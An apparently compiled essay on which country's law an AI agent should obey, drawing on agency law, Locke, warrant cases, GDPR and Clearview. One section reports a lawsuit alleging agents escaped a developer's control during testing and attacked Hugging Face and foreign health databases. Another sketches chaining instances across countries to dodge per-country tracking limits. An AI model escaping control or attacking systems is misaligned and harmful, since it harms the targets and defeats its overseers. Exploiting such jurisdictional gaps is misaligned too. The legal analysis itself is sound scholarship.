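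Agency law is only a model here. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the American rules, defines agency as a relationship that both sides assent to. An AI that can't consent to a government presumably can't consent to a principal either. Kolt uses the doctrine to identify problems with AI agents, and O'Keefe and colleagues also draw on it without proposing that courts apply all of it to software.

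An agent can also inherit only the obligations its principal has. If Simmons is right, an agent working for a naturalised American inherits a duty to obey American law, but an agent working for her native-born colleague does not. Fair play obliges the colleague to obey some laws, but not all of them. Klosko says it covers defence, public order and whatever else is needed to provide them, but concedes that it has trouble with museums and aid to the poor, so he adds other principles to fill the gaps. A rule about how employers may track former staff would probably need one of those principles too.

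Simmons would reply that the colleague still has a natural duty to support just governments. Senor doubts that Simmons can consistently say this. He imagines Jane, an anarchist who avoids every government benefit she reasonably can and refuses to pay tax. If the government has no right to her obedience, he argues, it acts unjustly when it jails her, and a government that treats its citizens this way is too unjust for the natural duty to apply. Fitting the punishment to the offence doesn't make it just, because if it did, the Boy Scouts could punish a car thief as rightfully as the police. If Senor is right, denying political obligation leaves most principals with very little duty to pass on to their agents.

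A designer can avoid this dispute by having the agent inherit its principal's *legal* duties, which exist whether or not philosophers can justify them. This is probably the most useful version of the view, but it gives up the moral explanation that made the three ties attractive, and legal duties can come from several states at once.

### The agent's own duty to obey the law

In agency law, an agent keeps its existing duties when it takes on a principal. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that an agent must obey only lawful instructions and remains personally liable for unlawful acts, even if the principal ordered them.

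If the Texan firm hired a private investigator in Berlin, Texan law would limit what the firm could ask her to do. She would also have to follow German law, even where it prohibited something Texan law allowed. The principal's law therefore sets only the minimum restrictions on a human agent, who may face others of her own.

An AI agent has no Berlin address to subject it to those further restrictions. If its own law were simply its principal's law, it would still refuse to help a Texan firm break Texan law, which is a real safeguard. But it would face fewer restrictions than the investigator it replaced, and the firm would have gained by using software. O'Keefe and colleagues call it "manifestly unjust" for an AI agent to owe less than a human agent would in an analogous situation. Avoiding that result requires some way to determine the agent's own law other than inheriting it from the principal.

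### Corporations and their home states

The law can give an artificial actor a home state, as it does for corporations. A corporation comes into existence when its founders register it under a particular state's law. O'Keefe and colleagues describe how that law also promotes legal compliance. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law. Directors who intentionally cause a company to break the law breach their duty of good faith to it. Because the founders apply for the charter, a corporation's tie to its home state looks more like express consent than most citizens' ties do. A legislature could create a similar register for AI agents.

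But a corporation's home law governs only part of what it does. Under the internal affairs rule, American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations among a company and its directors, officers and shareholders. The Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that a company could face conflicting demands if several states regulated these relations. The rule doesn't cover a company's relations with outsiders. If a lorry belonging to a Delaware corporation hits a pedestrian in Texas, the company can't insist on Delaware negligence law merely because it incorporated there. Letting founders pick a convenient home state is easier to tolerate because their choice doesn't determine what the company owes the pedestrian.

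An AI agent also has something like internal affairs, which might include who may give it instructions, whose instructions prevail when they conflict, and what records the developer may keep of its work. It would make sense for one state's law to govern these questions. But tracking a man in Germany is an external matter, more like the lorry accident, so the corporate comparison doesn't support applying the principal's law to it.

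### Several principals with different laws

O'Keefe and colleagues assume for simplicity that an agent has a single human principal, but acknowledge that more complicated arrangements may be more likely in practice. Suppose the firm in the monitoring case subscribes to a monitoring service instead of deploying the agent itself. A Dutch company runs the service and built it on the Californian developer's agent. The agent is now connected to people under three sets of laws.

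One answer is to follow the user's law, because the user sets the task and gets the result. But the Dutch company could then sell customers abroad a service that Dutch law forbids it to carry out. Another answer is to follow the prohibitions of all three places. This fits the principle that people can't delegate a power they don't have, but each company added to the chain may add restrictions. This approach also fails when one law requires what another forbids, as does obeying the laws of every candidate place at once.

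A third possibility divides the questions by role. Californian law would govern how the developer builds and tests the agent, Dutch law how the deployer runs the service, and Texan law what the user may ask for. The law treats a car's manufacturer, the company that rents it out and the driver in a similar way. This works well as long as the questions stay separate. But when the agent saves a post, the developer's design, the deployer's service and the user's request all contribute to the same act, and the agent must either save the post or not.

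### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026, a developer's home state applied its law to the actions of AI agents when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days in July 2026. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

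California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, with penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has found. The case has not yet gone to trial.

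Bonta's lawyers call the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and reject the idea that "rogue" AI systems were to blame. The suit therefore doesn't depend on whether the agents had legal duties. The state argues that OpenAI breached its own duties by testing dangerous models without enough protection and by misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI's connection to California is also unusually explicit, because the state obtained a commitment that the company would remain there, as the attorney general's office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

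The case is fairly easy for the view that an agent is bound by the law of those it serves. The agents escaped during OpenAI's own testing, so they had no customer in another state whose law might have applied instead of California's. The case would have been harder if a Texan customer had ordered the attack.

Some of the alleged victims were abroad. The state's lawyers list foreign government databases of sensitive health information among the targets. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four private groups sue OpenAI and other developers under the same Californian statute and cite unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. A Californian court could order OpenAI to make its testing safer, which would protect Australians too, but the order would not prevent Australia from applying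 its own law to the intrusion.

### Outsiders to the principal's law

A developer's home law protects foreigners only if it forbids what the agent does to them. An authoritarian government might use an agent to track its critics abroad, under a domestic law that permits or even requires the tracking. An agent that followed only its principal's law would comply.

None of the three ties gives the critics a reason to accept this. A critic born abroad never consented to that government's laws. If another state protects her, she is in Carl's position and owes any debt of fair play to the people of that state. She isn't a member of the government's political community either. Dworkin accepts that even a genuine community may require its members to treat outsiders unjustly, and that its obligations then conflict with justice.

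Defenders of inheritance can answer that persecution is wrong whatever the law, and that the ties create obligations only to reasonably decent states. This deals with the dictatorship, but not the ordinary case in which two decent states disagree. Texas and Germany might each have a reasonable privacy law passed by an elected legislature, and only one of those laws might allow the tracking. The former employee, we can assume, could vote in Germany but not in Texas. The firm's tie to Texas explains why the firm must obey Texan law, but not why that law should settle what the firm may do to him.

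Texas law permits tracking but doesn't require it, so an agent could decline the job without breaking that law, although it would disappoint its principal. The agent inherits limits from the firm, and the absence of a limit in Texas doesn't cancel one that exists elsewhere.

In the monitoring case, under this view, the agent should follow the law of Texas and the United States, while California law governs how the developer built it. If Texas or US law forbids the tracking, the agent should refuse, even though the former employee it would track is on another continent. If both allow it, nothing in this view rules out six months of surveillance. German law might still apply to the firm directly, but because the tracking affects someone in Germany, not because of the firm's ties to Texas. The principal's law is thus a sound minimum for the agent, but it isn't enough to justify the tracking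 to the former employee.

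## The view that an agent is bound by the law of the place where it is

A Texan on holiday in Singapore has to obey Singapore's laws, although she isn't a citizen, can't vote there and will fly home in a week. Almost nobody disputes this, and her duty doesn't come from her nationality or her employer. An AI agent with no home state might likewise have to obey the law of wherever it is, for as long as it is there.

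A tourist's duty to obey the law in Singapore is not a political obligation in the usual sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) limits to duties to one's own country. This makes the comparison between an agent and a tourist more promising, because one only has to show that the agent is in Singapore, not that it belongs to Singapore.

### Locke on visitors

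Locke (1689) gives the classic account of the visitor's duty in the *Second Treatise of Government*. He holds that only a person's own consent can make him subject to a government. That consent can be express, given by a promise or agreement, or tacit, given by having possessions in the government's territory or enjoying any part of it. Locke's examples of tacit consent are owning land, taking lodgings for a week and "travelling freely on the highway", and he concludes that simply being in the territory is enough.

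For Locke, tacit consent binds people only while they hold land in a country or are present there. A landowner who sells his land is free to join another commonwealth, whereas express consent normally makes a person a member for life. Locke compares the visitor to a guest in another man's household, who must follow its rules during his stay but doesn't join the family. Even foreigners who live their whole lives under a government don't become members unless they expressly join. Birthplace doesn't make anyone a member either, so a child born in France to English parents is the subject of neither king. By the same reasoning, an agent would owe nothing to the country where its developer trained it.

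The standard objection is that a person can be in a place without consenting to its laws. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, considers continued residence an especially weak candidate for tacit consent. Many people have no realistic way to leave their state, and anyone who leaves must live in another state that makes similar demands. Simmons takes from David Hume the point that if people have no real alternative to staying, their staying isn't voluntary and so can't bind them.

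The objection is weaker for tourists, who could have stayed at home. Christofidis, in *Why Prospective Migrants aren't Morally Obliged to Comply with Immigration Law*, thinks tourists plausibly do consent, because people generally understand that entering a country means agreeing to respect its laws. But they consent by knowingly and voluntarily choosing to enter. Christofidis imagines a walled village in a desert, with a sign at the gate requiring visitors to shave their heads before they leave. Travellers who enter by choice have consented to the rule, but a traveller who enters because he will otherwise die of thirst has not, even though he is just as present in the village.

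The agent in the monitoring case didn't choose to enter Singapore, and an agent usually has no information about where its computation is running. The firm in Texas may not know either, which puts it in a similar position to Alex in another of Christofidis's examples. Alex leaves his car in a car park that used to be free, unaware that the owner now charges. Parking there isn't consent to the fee, although Alex may owe it for some other reason.

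Locke's argument applies more easily to the developer than to its software. The developer knowingly rents machines in Singapore, which is much like taking Locke's lodgings for a week, so it tacitly consents to Singapore's laws in its use of those machines.

A visitor's duty to obey local law can be explained without consent. Tunick (1998), in *The Scope of Our Natural Duties*, discusses Waldron's example of a New Zealander visiting France. Fairness may require her to obey French law because she benefits from it during her stay. She must not steal, because stealing is wrong whatever the law. She should drive on the right because the French do, which Tunick notes has nothing to do with how just the French state is. The reasons specific to France depend on her being among French people and sharing their roads and police. An agent in a Singapore data centre uses electricity and cooling there,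 but the people it affects may all be somewhere else.

### Where a program is

A tourist is where her body is. A program has no single equivalent, and people could reasonably locate it in at least four places.

The server that runs the computation is the closest thing an agent has to a body. If the server is in Singapore, Singapore has power over what happens there, because its police can enter the data centre and its courts can order the owner to switch the machine off. But the server's location may have very little to do with the task, because companies choose sites for reasons such as cheap power, spare capacity and short distances to customers.

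A second candidate is the place where the developer stores the model's weights, the numbers from training that determine how the model responds. This adds little to the server's location, because a model can run only on machines that hold a copy of its weights, so the copy in use is already at the server. Any other copies, such as a backup in California, are idle. Their location matters for laws about the file itself, such as laws against stealing it, but it is a poor guide to what an agent running on another copy may do.

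The comparison with the traveller works best for an agent that controls a physical device. If an agent running on a server in Singapore steers a delivery robot through Berlin, the robot shares the pavement with people who expect it to stop where the local rules require. German traffic law should apply for much the same reason the New Zealander drives on the right, and the server's location seems irrelevant. The agent in the monitoring case controls no such device. It may operate a computer in the firm's Houston office, and it sends requests to whatever machines hold the former employee's posts, which could be in Ireland or Oregon.

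The fourth candidate is the user's location, and regulators already use something like it. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws apply to any company that makes its systems available to California residents, even if the company is in London or Tokyo. These laws bind companies, but a developer could apply the same test to its agents. One advantage is that users generally know where they are. But if the firm's manager checked on the tracking from a hotel in Tokyo, the agent would have to switch to Japanese law until she flew home, though the task hadn't changed. The agent could avoid this by following the law that binds the user even when she travels, but that test depends on her ties to Texas rather than her location.

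Kolt and colleagues propose that agents use location data. This data can give the coordinates of a server, a robot or a user's phone, but someone still has to decide which one counts as the agent's location.

### How a task moves without anyone moving it

The server's location would be an easier choice if each task stayed on one server. An agent works in many short steps. At each one, a program sends the model its instructions, its notes so far and the contents of the latest web page, and the model returns the next action. The machine doesn't have to keep anything between steps, so a load-balancing program can send each step to whichever data centre has room. If the Singapore site is busy, the next step can run in Japan. The engineers who wrote the load-balancing program didn't decide to move this particular task, and the user sees no difference.

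Court records from the last decade describe the same thing happening to stored data. In *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google* (Rueter 2017), a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania explains that Google's network automatically moved some kinds of data between sites to improve speed and reliability. It could split one file into parts and keep them in different countries. The data could also change countries after investigators applied for a warrant but before they served it. Google told the court that for some services it couldn't determine where a user's data was at a given time. In another warrant case, *In re Search of Info. Associated With Accounts*, the network moved data in and out of countries, according to the evidence, regardless of local laws meant to stop companies from handing it over.

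A company can fix where its agent runs. Microsoft told an American court that its cloud service was divided into regions and that most customer data generally stayed in the customer's region. A developer could likewise promise to run a German customer's agent only in Germany. But the location would then depend on a contract, and a developer that preferred lenient laws could promise to run its agents in a country that has them. A tourist also chooses where to go, but unlike the developer, she has to go there herself and live under the local laws. If the developer makes no promise about location, where the agent runs depends on network traffic at the time.

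### The Microsoft Ireland case

A dispute that began in December 2013 required American courts and legislators to decide how much the location of data should matter. According to the Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of an email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. Officials served it on Microsoft at its headquarters in Washington State. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin.

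The emails were in Dublin because of the country the customer had entered when signing up. Microsoft's system automatically moved accounts there based on that entry, which nobody verified, to keep data closer to customers. Staff in some of Microsoft's American offices could still retrieve the emails from their desks.

The government argued that the warrant, like a subpoena, required Microsoft to disclose something it controlled. The lower court agreed, but the appeal court held that Congress had written the Stored Communications Act of 1986 for use within the United States, and that the Act didn't authorise warrants for emails kept only on foreign servers. The magistrate judge had reasoned that the warrant placed duties on Microsoft only in America. The majority replied, in a passage quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that this gave too little weight to the data being stored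 in Dublin.

Lynch (2016), one of the judges, agreed with the result but was uneasy about what it meant. He pointed out that a customer's protection from an American warrant now depended on a private company's business decisions, because Microsoft could bring the emails back to the United States whenever it liked. Americans who told Microsoft they lived abroad also gained the protection. Lynch observed that behaviour can often be tied to one place because human bodies have physical limits, while electronic records can cross the world in seconds. He urged Congress to revise the statute.

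The Google case showed that the rule could keep data from investigators even in a domestic investigation. The account holders lived in the United States, and the suspected crimes and the communications had taken place entirely there. Google nevertheless declined to produce any data that it couldn't confirm was on an American server. Only employees in the United States had authority to retrieve the data for investigators, so if an American warrant couldn't reach it, investigators had no other way to get it. Rueter ordered Google to comply, citing an older rule that the test for business documents is "control, not location".

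Congress adopted that test in the CLOUD Act, enacted on 23 March 2018. A provider must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice (2018) told the Supreme Court that the Act had resolved the dispute and that the government had obtained a new warrant. The Court then ended the case without ruling on the original question (U.S. Supreme Court, *United States v. Microsoft Corp*, 2018).

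The CLOUD Act covers what providers must disclose and doesn't settle which law an AI agent should follow, but its history is a reason to be wary of using the server's location to decide. Locke thought that a government had direct power over land and reached people only through their use of it. Under the CLOUD Act, American officials start from the company and reach the data through it, wherever the data is. The law changed because the data's location had become too easy to alter and had too little to do with anything that mattered to the investigation. The same problem arises when an AI agent's task moves between data centres.

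Control gives a less definite answer for agents than for emails. Microsoft could retrieve the messages by itself, but in the monitoring case the firm can cancel the task, the developer can change or withdraw the model, and the owner of the data centre can cut the power. A court could usefully give orders to any of them, and they may be in different countries. The state where the machine stands also still has an interest, even if someone elsewhere controls the machine. Ireland and the European Commission both filed briefs in the Supreme Court in support of neither side. Lynch had asked how Americans would react if France or Saudi Arabia claimed the right to regulate what Americans did at home.

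### One model or many instances

Where the agent is also depends on what "the agent" refers to. It could be the model, which is the trained system that all of the developer's customers use, or an instance, which is a single running copy of the model with one task to do.

If the agent is the model, it is in every country where a data centre runs it. It would therefore be subject to dozens of legal systems at once, whereas Locke's traveller on the highway is subject to one at a time. If one host country forbade AI agents to collect people's public posts, the ban would apply to the model even while it collected posts for a customer on another continent, because the model would still be present in the host country. The law of each host country would then restrict the model's work everywhere.

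If the agent is an instance, much of this difficulty disappears. Suppose an instance on a French server books a table in Lyon for someone who lives there. The instance is in France by any reasonable test, whatever other instances are doing in Brazil. Thousands of instances can follow different local laws, just as the staff of a multinational company do. The developer still has to train one model that can handle all of those laws, but no single task requires it to follow more than one country's law.

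That works only for tasks that stay within one country. The instance in the monitoring case has one task and one user, but the user is in Texas, the computation is in Singapore and the posts may be on a machine in a third place. Counting instances separately narrows the possible legal systems from those of every country where the model runs to those of the few countries this task involves, but the original question remains for those few.

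Instances are also harder to count than employees. A six-month task probably takes many separate runs. A new run might start each morning, read the notes from the day before and add to them. Agents can also create other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* distinguishes sub-agents, which carry out part of a task and often disappear afterwards, from copies that persist and do work of their own. It calls an agent and all the agents acting under its authority a "collection". Currently, an agent can add to its collection without anyone registering the new agents or recording the authority they act under.

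O'Keefe, who argues for giving AI agents actual legal duties, suggests that the law may need new doctrines to determine when instances of the same model, or of similar models, should count as identical actors. O'Keefe leaves open what the doctrines should be, but they would matter a great deal if an agent were bound by the law of its server's location. Suppose six countries each forbid anyone to track a private person for more than thirty days. A firm could run one instance in each country and have each pass its notes to the next after thirty days. If the instances are separate actors, none has broken the law of the place where it was, but the firm has a file covering six months.

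Treating all instances of a model as one actor would close this gap, but it would bring back the problem of a model that is everywhere at once. A narrower rule could combine only instances working on the same task under the same instructions. The six trackers would then count as one actor, and the instance booking a table in Lyon would stay separate. But the combined tracker would have been in six countries, so someone would still have to choose among their laws.

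### The monitoring case

If the agent is wherever its server is, it should follow Singapore's law. Singapore has a fair claim to regulate the data centre, and the developer should respect any rules about what it may run there. It is much harder to see why Singapore's law should decide whether a Texan firm may compile a file on a former employee in Germany, when neither has any connection with Singapore. If the balancing program sent the next day's work to Japan, Singapore's law would stop applying while the agent kept adding to the file, and the former employee would be no better or worse off.

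The other candidates place the agent outside Singapore. The user's location places it in Texas, and control places it in Texas and California. The agent already has reason to follow those states' laws because of the people it serves. German and European law may also apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that the European Union's rules depend on an agent's external effects and not its internal architecture. These laws would apply because the tracking affects someone in Germany, even though the agent has never been there in any of the four senses.

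## The view that an agent is bound by the law of the people it affects

The former employee in the monitoring case has no dealings with Singapore and cannot vote in Texas. If the tracking harms anyone, it harms him, and German and European privacy law exists to protect people in his position. So perhaps anyone whose actions affect him, whether in person or through software, should respect the law that protects him where he lives.

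### Laws made by the people they protect

People in a democracy decide together how much protection they want from one another, including how long a company may keep a file on someone who has left it. They argue and vote, and the losing side puts up with the result. A foreigner who ignores that result because they can't enforce it against him substitutes his own judgment for theirs, and he won't have to live with the consequences. Software makes this much cheaper, because the Texan firm no longer has to pay an investigator in Berlin.

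Two principles from democratic theory seem to support this argument. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin (2007) points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that nobody can identify the right voters in advance, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. He concludes that the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything. The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say to those whom a state coerces. Arash Abizadeh (2008) uses it in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* to argue that a state must justify its border controls to the foreigners they keep out as well as to its own citizens.

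Both principles concern who should help make a decision, and it takes a further argument to show that outsiders must obey that decision. On Goodin's principle, the former employee should have a say in the firm's decision to track him, because it affects him. People can't vote on every act of surveillance, but German privacy law could stand in for his say, because it is the closest that people in his position have come to stating what they will accept.

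But German law also affects the firm, whose managers have no vote in Germany. Abizadeh's principle helps the former employee even less. Texas law leaves the firm free to watch him but doesn't threaten him with anything. A German regulator, however, would be threatening the managers with a fine. David Miller replied to Abizadeh that blocking one option while leaving many others open is prevention and not coercion, and the managers do have many other options. But most criminal prohibitions also block one option at a time, and hardly anyone denies that they are coercive.

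A better reason to favour the former employee is that the firm chose to make contact. The firm can avoid German privacy law by leaving people in Germany alone, but he would have to stop posting in public to avoid the firm. It seems fair that whoever starts the contact should have to learn the other side's rules. This reason has the advantage of not depending on voting. Children and most foreign residents can't vote in German federal elections, but the firm has no more right to track them than anyone else.

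### How far states claim to reach

States have long applied their laws to foreigners who cause harm from outside their borders. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice split evenly, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court held that a state may not exercise its power inside another state's territory without permission, but may apply its own law to acts abroad unless a rule forbids it. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, and lawyers still disagree about how much of the general rule survives.

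American courts developed a more specific version, the effects doctrine, in competition law. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand considered an agreement that foreign companies had made abroad to restrict aluminium production. He held that a state may impose liability on foreigners for conduct abroad if they intended it to have effects within the state and it did. Other governments resented this reach, and in 1980 Britain passed an act that let ministers forbid British companies to comply with foreign measures of this kind.

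Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers organisations established in the European Union wherever they handle the data. It also covers organisations established elsewhere if they handle data about people in the Union in connection with offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour there. The person's nationality doesn't matter. An American who moves to Munich gains the protection, but a German citizen living in Taiwan isn't covered when he uses a local bank.

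Article 2 of the EU's AI Act uses a different connection. It covers companies anywhere that put AI systems on the European market, and providers and deployers outside the Union if the system's output is used inside it. Svantesson, in *AI and Private International Law*, finds the reason for the second rule fair but thinks the rule may extend further than its drafters intended. He imagines an AI system outside Europe that generates sounds for music software. If someone in the Union uses the sounds, the Act could apply to their maker, although the system is harmless and may have had no other link to Europe. The Act's preamble is narrower, because it refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, but Article 2 doesn't include that word.

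### Yahoo and Google

In 2000 the French anti-racism group LICRA and the French Jewish student group UEJF sued Yahoo in Paris because users of its American auction site were selling Nazi memorabilia. French law prohibited displaying such objects, and people in France could see the listings. Yahoo argued that the site was for Americans, that its servers were in the United States and that it couldn't tell where its visitors were. The judge noted that Yahoo showed French visitors advertisements in French. A panel of experts told him that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French visitors from their internet addresses, and perhaps 90 per cent if it also asked them where they were. In November he ordered Yahoo to block access to the listings from France or pay 100,000 francs a day.

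The order covered only what people in France could see. A few weeks later, Yahoo banned most such items from its auctions worldwide, though it denied that the order was the reason. Americans therefore also lost access to listings that American law allowed. A federal judge in California then held that the First Amendment prevented American courts from enforcing the French order, but an appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006 without settling that question. A French court could claim to regulate an American company, but it could not be sure that an American court would enforce its orders.

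*Google v. CNIL* (2019) concerned how far a remedy must extend once a law applies. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their names. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for not removing such links from its sites worldwide. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law required removal only for searches made within the EU. It added that EU law doesn't forbid a national regulator from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

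These two cases show that the view is more practical than it first appears. A company can show one set of search results in Paris and another in Houston, and an agent could similarly apply German rules to people in Germany and Texas rules to people in Texas.

### Clearview AI

The closest real parallel to the monitoring case is Clearview AI, an American company that copies pictures of faces from public web pages. According to the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), programs called crawlers collect the pictures along with accompanying text, profile names and links. An algorithm converts each face into numbers and stores similar faces close together. A police force can then upload a photograph of a stranger and receive other pictures of the same person from a database of tens of billions. The crawlers don't bypass passwords or privacy settings.

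In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7,552,800 for its handling of British residents' data. Clearview had no office in Britain. A few British clients had made 721 searches in a trial of its service, but the trial ended in March 2020, and its later clients included some in the United States, Brazil and Panama. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears the first appeal against such penalties, ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction, because Clearview served foreign law enforcement and security bodies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025.

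Clearview argued that it didn't monitor anyone, since it only collected and sorted pictures, and that monitoring requires someone to watch. The judges disagreed and saw no need for a human watcher. They accepted the regulator's comparison with a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby. The hotel monitors its guests even if nobody ever plays the recording, because it makes the recording so that someone can look at it later. This part of the ruling applies readily to AI agents.

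The judges also held that Clearview would fall under the law even if only its clients did the monitoring, because the GDPR covers processing that is "related to" monitoring by someone else. Clearview's barrister conceded that on an ordinary reading her client would be in "grave difficulty", but argued that courts should read a law's foreign reach as narrowly as its language allows, out of respect for other states. The judges replied that the legislators had expressly given this law effect abroad, so ordinary interpretation applied. They also rejected an exception for companies that do very little monitoring, though they accepted that proportionality could matter when a tribunal reviews the penalty.

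The Upper Tribunal ruled only on jurisdiction and returned the case to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law. *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Ashfords, reports that Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) gives the grounds of appeal as described by Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the regulator. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, and the group argues that the appeal must fail if Clearview does. Even if the regulator wins, it may struggle to collect the fine, because American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines.

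### Every law everywhere

If affecting people is enough to make their law apply, anyone who puts something online may have to follow every law in the world. Svantesson compares an email from Greece to Malta about someone in Australia, which mainly involves three countries' laws, with a social media post by someone who has friends in a hundred countries. He calls it "hyper regulation" when the applicable laws are too complex to comply with and there is a real risk that a state will enforce some of them.

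The monitoring case has the same problem on a small scale. The former employee's friends reply to his posts from Poland, Brazil and India, and an agent that saves whole conversations collects data about them too. Kolt and colleagues note that affected third parties complicate the choice of jurisdiction, and here the firm may not know who those parties are.

David Johnson and David Post made the classic argument from this problem in *Law and Borders* (1996). They observed that people on either side of a border usually live under different governments, have a say in those governments and feel the effects of different acts. A border also lets travellers know when they have entered another country. They argued that a website is equally available everywhere, so if its effects in one country justify that country's control over it, every other country can claim control on the same grounds. They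 proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place where users and the operators of online services would develop their own rules.

Jack Goldsmith replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) that people online are still in real places and affect people in other real places, much like a factory whose smoke drifts across a border. Courts had long had rules, though untidy ones, for such disputes. He also argued that the threat of universal regulation was exaggerated, because a state can usually enforce its law only against those with people or property in its territory, so most users have little to fear from distant governments. Post answered in 2002 that rules suited to occasional cross-border disputes may not work when nearly every act crosses a border.

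Goldsmith was largely right about how the internet developed. No separate law of cyberspace emerged, and large companies learned to block content country by country. But his point about enforcement is much less reassuring for AI agents. A blogger in Ohio can safely ignore most foreign laws because they can't be enforced against him. An agent designed to obey the law isn't supposed to reason that way. If it followed German law only when Germany could punish its principal, it would be close to what O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI henchman. An agent told to comply whether or not anyone can enforce the law faces all the laws the blogger could ignore, so it needs some other way to reduce their number.

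### Acts aimed at a country

A narrower test requires the actor to have aimed the act at a country, not just that the act had an effect there. European consumer law uses this test. In *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), the Court of Justice held that a business doesn't direct its activities to a country just because people there can open its website. Courts look for signs such as the site's language and currency, or a telephone number with an international code. Hand similarly required that the aluminium companies had intended to affect American trade.

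This test works well for Svantesson's music software, since its maker aimed at nobody in Europe. It also treats the former employee differently from his friends. The firm gave the agent his name and told it to follow him, so the act is aimed at a person in Germany, while the agent collects the replies from Brazil and India only incidentally. The agent should still discard the friends' data where it can, but it needn't apply the law of every country from which someone might reply.

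The test handles the most indiscriminate conduct badly, because such conduct is aimed at no country in particular. The British regulator's barrister described Clearview's crawlers as searching for "every single picture that exists of every single person". If aim were essential, British law would bind a detective following one Londoner, but Clearview could escape it because it collects everyone's face. The Upper Tribunal avoided that result by treating the systematic collection as monitoring. A sensible version of the test would therefore also cover serious or systematic effects that the actor could easily foresee. This version is less tidy, because a designer would have to judge which effects are serious enough.

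Svantesson proposes a different limit, which he calls market sovereignty. A state may regulate online conduct if it can effectively shut the actor out of the market to which the conduct relates. He would add safeguards, including a way for courts to weigh the interests involved. The idea suits companies that sell things, but it wouldn't help the former employee if the Texan firm sells nothing in Germany.

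### When a claim to bind creates a duty

A legislature can claim authority over anyone. Article 38 of Hong Kong's national security law of 2020 covers offences committed outside Hong Kong by people who don't live there. A Texan who calls for Hong Kong's independence on a Texan website may violate it, but few people would think she has done something morally wrong. In Simmons's terms, the law applies to her only weakly, as the Institute's rules did to him.

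An act can also wrong someone even when the law of her country doesn't cover it. In the Clearview case, all sides agreed that the company's foreign state clients fell outside British and European data protection law, because one state doesn't regulate another in this way. A foreign police force that used the database to harass a journalist in London would still wrong her.

So a law's reach isn't enough to show that outsiders have a moral duty to follow it. The case for such a duty is strongest when the law protects people from something an outsider is doing to them and those people, or others in their position, had a fair part in making the law. The outsider must also be able to know that he is affecting someone in the law's jurisdiction. German privacy law meets these conditions in the monitoring case, but the Hong Kong provision doesn't when applied to the Texan.

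The moral case for this view doesn't support obeying every law that the affected people live under. Suppose a woman lives in a country where the law requires her husband's permission to travel, and she asks an agent to book her a flight without it. The booking affects both of them and local law forbids it, so an agent that must always follow the law of the people it affects would have to refuse. But the moral case rests on respect for the protections people have chosen for themselves, and this law protects nobody from the agent. The agent's developer might still comply for a separate reason, which is that the country would otherwise prosecute its staff.

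### The monitoring case under the GDPR

Whether the GDPR covers the Texan firm depends on several conditions. The first is that someone is processing personal data. Posts linked to an identifiable man are personal data, and collecting and storing them is processing. It does not matter that the posts are public, just as it did not matter in Clearview's case that the pictures were.

The GDPR places its main duties on the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and lesser ones on a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The firm set the task, so it is the controller. The developer is probably a processor if its systems handle the posts for the firm, and a controller for any use it makes of the posts for its own purposes. The agent is neither, because both definitions cover only persons, public authorities and similar bodies.

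The GDPR would apply if the firm had a branch in Munich and carried out the tracking as part of the branch's work. If the firm has no presence in the Union, the regulation applies only if the former employee is in the Union and the processing relates to monitoring his behaviour there, since the firm isn't offering him goods or services. He lives in Germany, so the first condition is met, but the regulation may not cover the processing of posts about what he did on holiday in Thailand.

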